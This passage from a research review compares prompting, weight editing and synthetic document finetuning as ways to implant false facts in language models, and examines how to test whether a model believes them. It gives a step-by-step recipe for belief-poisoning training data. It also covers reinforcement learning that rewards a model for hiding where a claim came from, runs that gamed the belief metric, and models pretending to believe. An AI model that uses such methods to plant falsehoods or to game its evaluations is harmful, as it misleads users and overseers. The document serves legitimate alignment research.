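Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this. In GPT-J, suppressing information about the subject at the last token in layers 17 to 19 made the final answer to two-step questions less likely, but it had little effect when the question named the subject. The model must therefore reach the answer by different paths in the two cases. Different paths could still draw on the same weights further along, and the localization results show how easily an edit can override information it did not replace.

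Experiments that add no new fact could settle the matter. A researcher could disable the deep lookup of Spain's capital in an unedited model, then ask "What is the capital of Spain?" and the version that describes Spain without naming it. If only the second answer disappeared, the recall question would be measuring a copy of the fact that multi-step reasoning does not use. If both disappeared, the recall question would be measuring something that reasoning depends on, and edits that bypass it would be at fault.

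## Prompting, weight edits and training on documents compared

A researcher can install a false fact in a model by stating it in the prompt, editing the weights, or training the model on text that assumes it. Suppose the three resulting models all give the new answer to a recall question, but only one uses the fact in other tasks or keeps to it when challenged. The models are then in different states despite having the same recall score, and the researcher would need other evidence to decide which of them, if any, has the belief.

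Slocum and colleagues made this comparison in October 2025 with Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, far more than the models in most editing experiments. They assessed belief depth by testing whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly, whether it keeps to the fact under scrutiny, and whether its hidden states represent the fact much as they represent true facts.

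### Training on documents that assume the fact

Models learn most of their facts by predicting text that takes those facts for granted. Synthetic document finetuning imitates this process:

1. Write a universe context, the description of a world in which the fact is true.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each type, write them, and revise them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long. Generating them cost about $80 per fact.
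3. Put the same short tag in front of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict the text of the documents and web pages.

For a document with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training lowers

$$-\sum_{t}\log P(x_t\mid \text{tag},x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The sum leaves out the tag, so the model never learns to produce it. This objective contains no fact-recall item, whereas ROME chooses its edit by the effect on the model's response to one. After document training, even a direct question therefore differs in format from the training text, although the documents state the fact thousands of times.

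The tag and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the trained fact where it isn't relevant. Without them, a model trained on a false account of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The tag gives the model a cue for when to talk about the fact.

The training changes the weights through low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing ones. The main experiments used rank 64, but rank 1 also worked after ten passes through the documents instead of one. ROME's edits are also rank 1, though each changes only one layer, so low rank alone does not explain why they fail to carry over to facts that follow from them.

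### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Facts | Example | What the fact contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
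| After the cutoff | 5 | The United States abandoned its "Liberation Day" tariffs of April 2025 before imposing them | Nothing in the training data |

The published list may include the true version of some facts by mistake. One entry describes attacks on Minnesota legislators in June 2025, which really happened.

For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers used whichever worked best on one of their belief tests. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit. They split each universe context into single-sentence claims, and another model rewrote every claim as a subject with an old and a new object.

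#### Using the fact

One of the egregious false facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model uses it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for commercial kitchens, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on the fact because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

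Prompting and document training both did well on these tests, except that egregious facts had less influence on practical tasks. Some effects reached distant topics. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one detail of the story and leaving the rest as it was.

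The implanted facts also carried over to other languages. The documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as in English. The English weight edits, by contrast, barely changed answers in Hindi, Urdu or Chinese. This suggests that the edits failed to carry over at least partly because of how they were made, and that models do not have to learn a fact separately in each language. The comparison is loose because the languages differ and Llama 3.3 is much larger than the models in the cross-lingual experiments.

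#### Keeping to the fact under challenge

Prompting and document training gave different results when the researchers challenged the models. They used three challenges: telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and having Claude argue against the fact for four turns.

Prompted models often gave up the false claim, while document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was egregious. The Kansas example is typical. Voters rejected the amendment, but when warned about false training, the document-trained model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models gave the true result.

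In tests on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on six implanted facts. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not truly change a model's underlying beliefs. That is plausible, but the challenge is a harder test for prompting than for document training. A prompted model still has its original knowledge of the Kansas vote in its weights, and the warning about false training is another instruction competing with the first. Document training may have weakened the original knowledge, so the model has less of it to use when challenged.

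Persistence is also an imperfect sign of belief, because a sensible person changes their mind when shown good evidence. The document-trained models gave up the implanted fact much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. This may reflect a general tendency to accept search results, because the unedited model was just as easily swayed by a result that supported the falsehood.

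The most awkward case was the inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. The document-trained model used the law to solve physics problems but marked it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. A recall question would detect only the first behavior. The model resembles the people Schwitzgebel describes, who neither quite have a belief nor quite lack it.

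#### Truth probes

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state h and outputs the probability that a statement is true:

$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted facts. After both prompting and document training, the probe usually rated the false version true and the true version false, except for the most egregious facts. Prompted models readily drop the fact when challenged, but the probe gives similar results for both methods, so it is no better than a recall question at separating them.

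A stricter probe did find a difference. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on documents for 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it.

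A model may believe a false fact even if a probe can distinguish it from true ones. Part of the probe's signal came from a feature for things that are normal or expected, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than web pages do. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe's result reflects this difference.

### Equal recall, unequal use

The AlphaEdit results don't show whether recall identifies a belief, because AlphaEdit did badly on direct questions as well. Slocum and colleagues made a better comparison, using only models trained on documents. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts were used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. The resulting models scored about the same on direct questions, but those trained on more varied documents did much better on tests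 of use.

Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report the same gap in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describing it as one of the biggest obstacles in their work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. Their models recalled the implanted information well when asked directly, but it often didn't affect their reasoning and actions in later tests.

These results are direct evidence that we can't tell from a recall question how widely a model will use a fact. Recall questions still measure something important, since a model that can't recall a fact is unlikely to use it. Højmark and Scheurer call their difficulty a "saliency problem", meaning that the model has the information but the situation doesn't bring it to mind. People have the same problem with facts they undoubtedly believe.

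Some of the remedies may produce the desired behavior, but they also bring the test close to being another recall question. To make models use a rule about European software regulation, Højmark and Scheurer suggest training on documents about the tested task, such as how the rule applies when rewriting a particular kind of program. They had even more success putting the test prompts in front of the training documents, though this badly damaged some models.

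#### Plausibility

How well document training works also depends on the model's initial predictions. Slocum and colleagues gave the unedited model a choice between the true and false versions of each fact and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability predicted how well training implanted the false fact, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

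Implausible facts also need more varied evidence. One egregious example is that programmers routinely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. The model agreed with this in 80% of its answers to open questions after training once on 40,000 documents, but in only 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000 distinct ones. Agreement with more plausible facts hardly fell.

Editing methods have to be compared on facts that are equally plausible to the unedited model. CounterFact uses false objects to which the unedited model assigns low probability, so a method tested on it has a harder task than one tested on recent news. Facts about events after the model's training cutoff are also a poor test of *changing* a belief, because the model has no earlier belief to change.

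### Rival explanations

The documents may state the consequences that the tests cover. One subtle fact is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. To test whether a model would use this fact, the researchers asked for improvements to a high-frequency trading algorithm. The universe context states that high-frequency trading firms build the effect into their algorithms, and the task mentions that traders seem to cluster at certain percentage levels. The document-trained model recommended doing what the firms do and repeated three percentages from the universe context, which looks much more like recall than inference.

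The bakery budget is a better test because fewer documents are likely to discuss it. But varied documents cover more topics than paraphrases do, so even the results of the experiment on variety may partly reflect how many of the tested consequences appeared in the training documents. A stricter experiment would train only on documents that mention none of the tested consequences.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes another useful design. It tests statements that the implanted fact R should make more likely without implying them. For such a statement B,

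$$P(B)<P(B\mid R)<1$$

The study also tests the negation of each statement, which helps identify models that agree with any statement they are given. Control models trained on unrelated text show how much extra training alone changes the answers.

#### Judges and discarded answers

The scoring rules affect the size of the results. Slocum and colleagues discard answers that the judging model labels ambiguous, but their instructions define ambiguity differently from test to test. An answer that mentions neither version of the fact usually counts in favor of the true one on questions about causal implications, whereas on rough estimates it counts as ambiguous and is discarded.

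Suppose 30 of 100 answers rely on the false fact, 10 explicitly rely on the true one, and 60 mention neither. The first rule gives a score of 30%, and the second gives 30 out of 40, or 75%. The same rules apply to every editing method, so they can't create a difference between two models that answer alike. But the two kinds of score can't be compared with each other, and a high score on estimates could come from a minority of answers.

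Refusals cause a similar problem because the scores exclude them. On open questions about events after the cutoff, the unedited model declined to answer about 50% of the time and the document-trained model about 20%.

#### A poor fit for AlphaEdit

The universe contexts are hard to split into the short factual sentences that AlphaEdit needs. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is short, but it doesn't identify the amendment. Adding "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment" identifies it, but the hidden state that AlphaEdit uses as a key then mixes the subject with everything before it. Slocum and colleagues tried many rewordings of each claim and found no consistent improvement.

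This makes their result a good reason for caution about installing a complicated story with AlphaEdit, but weak evidence about simple facts such as the Louvre's location. A fairer comparison would use all three methods to install facts from CounterFact or RippleEdits in the same model, and match the methods on recall before comparing anything else.

#### Belief or pretense

A model might also act as if it had been told to play along. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* tests this on Llama 3.3 with the false claim that honey spoils quickly. It uses four belief measures from earlier work on document training: two kinds of multiple-choice question, an open question, and a task in which the model reasons about which of two versions is true. When a system prompt told the model to pretend the claim was true, the model scored 100% on all four.

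A measure can't establish belief if a model that is openly pretending can get a perfect score. Training on documents could have the same effect as an instruction to pretend, and a researcher who keeps adjusting the training to raise the score might select for that effect. This possibility weakens a reply considered in the post, that nobody tells a document-trained model to pretend, just as nobody normally adds hormones to a urine sample before a pregnancy test.

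Slocum and colleagues tried a similar prompt. The pretending model did well on ordinary questions but poorly when told to scrutinize its reasoning, which they take as evidence that document-trained models aren't merely pretending. In the honey experiment, however, the pretending model scored almost 100% even when warned that it had been trained on something false. Whether scrutiny exposes pretense seems to depend on how the researcher words the two instructions.

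Tests that set the falsehood against another goal may work better, because a model that is only pretending should stop when its answer could hurt someone. In Slocum and colleagues' version of this test, models trained on documents about subtle facts and events before the cutoff kept to the falsehood much more often than pretending models. The post failed to show the same thing with a dangerous falsehood, that bleach is a good sports drink. No method scored above 20%, and the pretending model scored highest. The document-trained model had barely learned the falsehood, so this result is weak evidence about document training in general.

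When Slocum and colleagues added a notice to each training document saying that it was false, models still absorbed all but the egregious facts. When they instead trained models on conversations that included an instruction to pretend, and then removed the instruction, the models stopped giving the false answers. This is good evidence that document training and role-play change a model differently. But a person who read 40,000 articles labeled as false would have no reason to believe them, so whatever the models acquire from the documents, they don't acquire it by weighing evidence as a careful reader would.

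There is no independent standard for settling these cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether document training has implanted a belief is essentially the same problem as finding out what an unedited model believes. Researchers therefore can't use document training to create models with known beliefs and then test recall questions against them.

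### One model for any fact

Document training normally takes a separate run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that accepts any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts, put each document's fact in the tag before it, and trained the model to predict the document given the tagged fact. They also included some true facts, as well as ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag, so that the model would behave normally when the tag had no bearing on the question.

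They then tested facts that were not in the training data. An answer counts toward the *belief rate* if it treats the fact as true and neither the answer nor the reasoning before it mentions the tag or prompt as the source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 without this training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added roughly 0.1.

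The low starting score doesn't mean that the original model rejected nearly every fact. In a related test with 80 facts, it went along with the false fact 30% of the time, but only 8% of the time without mentioning the prompt. A model that cites a source may also believe the claim, just as someone who says "according to the briefing, the meeting has moved" may well believe that it has. The measure helps show whether a fact passes as the model's own knowledge, which is a narrower question than whether the model believes it.

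The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On facts from RippleEdits and from FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. On the researchers' own test facts, it rose from about 0.54 to about 0.76. The 0.54 is lower than the 0.65 reported elsewhere for 100 facts, so the headline scores may include some answers that cite the prompt. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt.

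On causal implications and rough estimates, the single model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact, except for events after the cutoff. It did worse on questions that presupposed the true fact and when a user pushed back. In one test of 80 facts, it stuck to the false fact through two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

#### Training against the measure

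Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose further and, on some tests, matched the rate from separate document training. They warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, because the reward was almost the same as the score.

Before this training, silence about the tag was some evidence that the model treated the fact as its own knowledge, because nothing had directly rewarded silence. How strong that evidence is depends on the ratio

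$$\frac{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{belief})}{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{no belief})}$$

If models with the belief stay silent 90% of the time and models without it 10% of the time, silence is 9 times as likely from a model with the belief. If the reward then raises those rates to 95% and 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and silence is almost no evidence that a model has the belief.

The unsuccessful runs illustrate the danger. In one, the model earned a perfect belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning. In another, which set a minimum length for the reasoning, 17% of the rewarded answers did not show genuine belief. Even in a published example judged free of citations, the model's reasoning includes the phrase "as per the given account". The question asked for an answer "based on this account", so its wording encouraged the model to go along with the account.

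ROME's efficacy scores have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Slocum and colleagues used a belief test to choose the best of 20 prompts, which is a milder case.

Sutradhar and Roger also ran a check that the reward did not target. They applied a Jacobian lens to the model's hidden states to estimate which words a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten. Just after a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words per layer, compared with 0.007 after a true fact. After document training with tags, the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones.

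The trained model therefore no longer flagged the tagged fact as false, but it had also become less likely to flag anything. For untagged false statements in the system prompt, the count fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Before reinforcement learning, the count did not predict which of the 80 facts the model would keep under push-back (the correlation was 0.03). After it, the correlation was −0.37, which is in the expected direction and clearly different from zero.

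### Damage to other knowledge

Tests of use and persistence can't detect unwanted changes elsewhere. To look for these, Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. For each entity e, they calculated

$$p(e)=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real})+P(\text{fictional})}$$

The study compared 24 real entities with 24 invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite. The second row of the table shows the average across 25 models, each trained on documents about a single false fact.

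| Model | Real entities, average p | Invented entities, average p | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Separate document training | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| One model with tagged facts | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Training on one false fact made the model much more likely to accept unrelated invented names as real. The effect was much smaller for famous fiction such as Hogwarts, where the difference fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. Three standard capability tests showed no clear decline in any of the models, so they would not have detected the damage. Each of the separate models was trained on 10,000 documents. Sutradhar and Roger don't mention including ordinary web pages in that training, so mixing them in, as Slocum and colleagues did, might do less harm.

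Højmark and Scheurer found other side effects. One of their models, gpt-oss-120b, ended 2% to 10% of its answers in gibberish, and some of their document-trained models scored lower on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following. Another researcher replied that their team had avoided the loss of capability in Nemotron 3, a 120-billion-parameter model, by training on the documents before the final stage of ordinary training.

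The confusion about invented names matters for measuring belief depth. A model that has become less critical of unfamiliar claims in general will also accept the implanted fact more readily, use it more often and object to it less. To distinguish this from belief in the particular fact, a researcher could ask the trained model about equally implausible claims that were not in its training documents.
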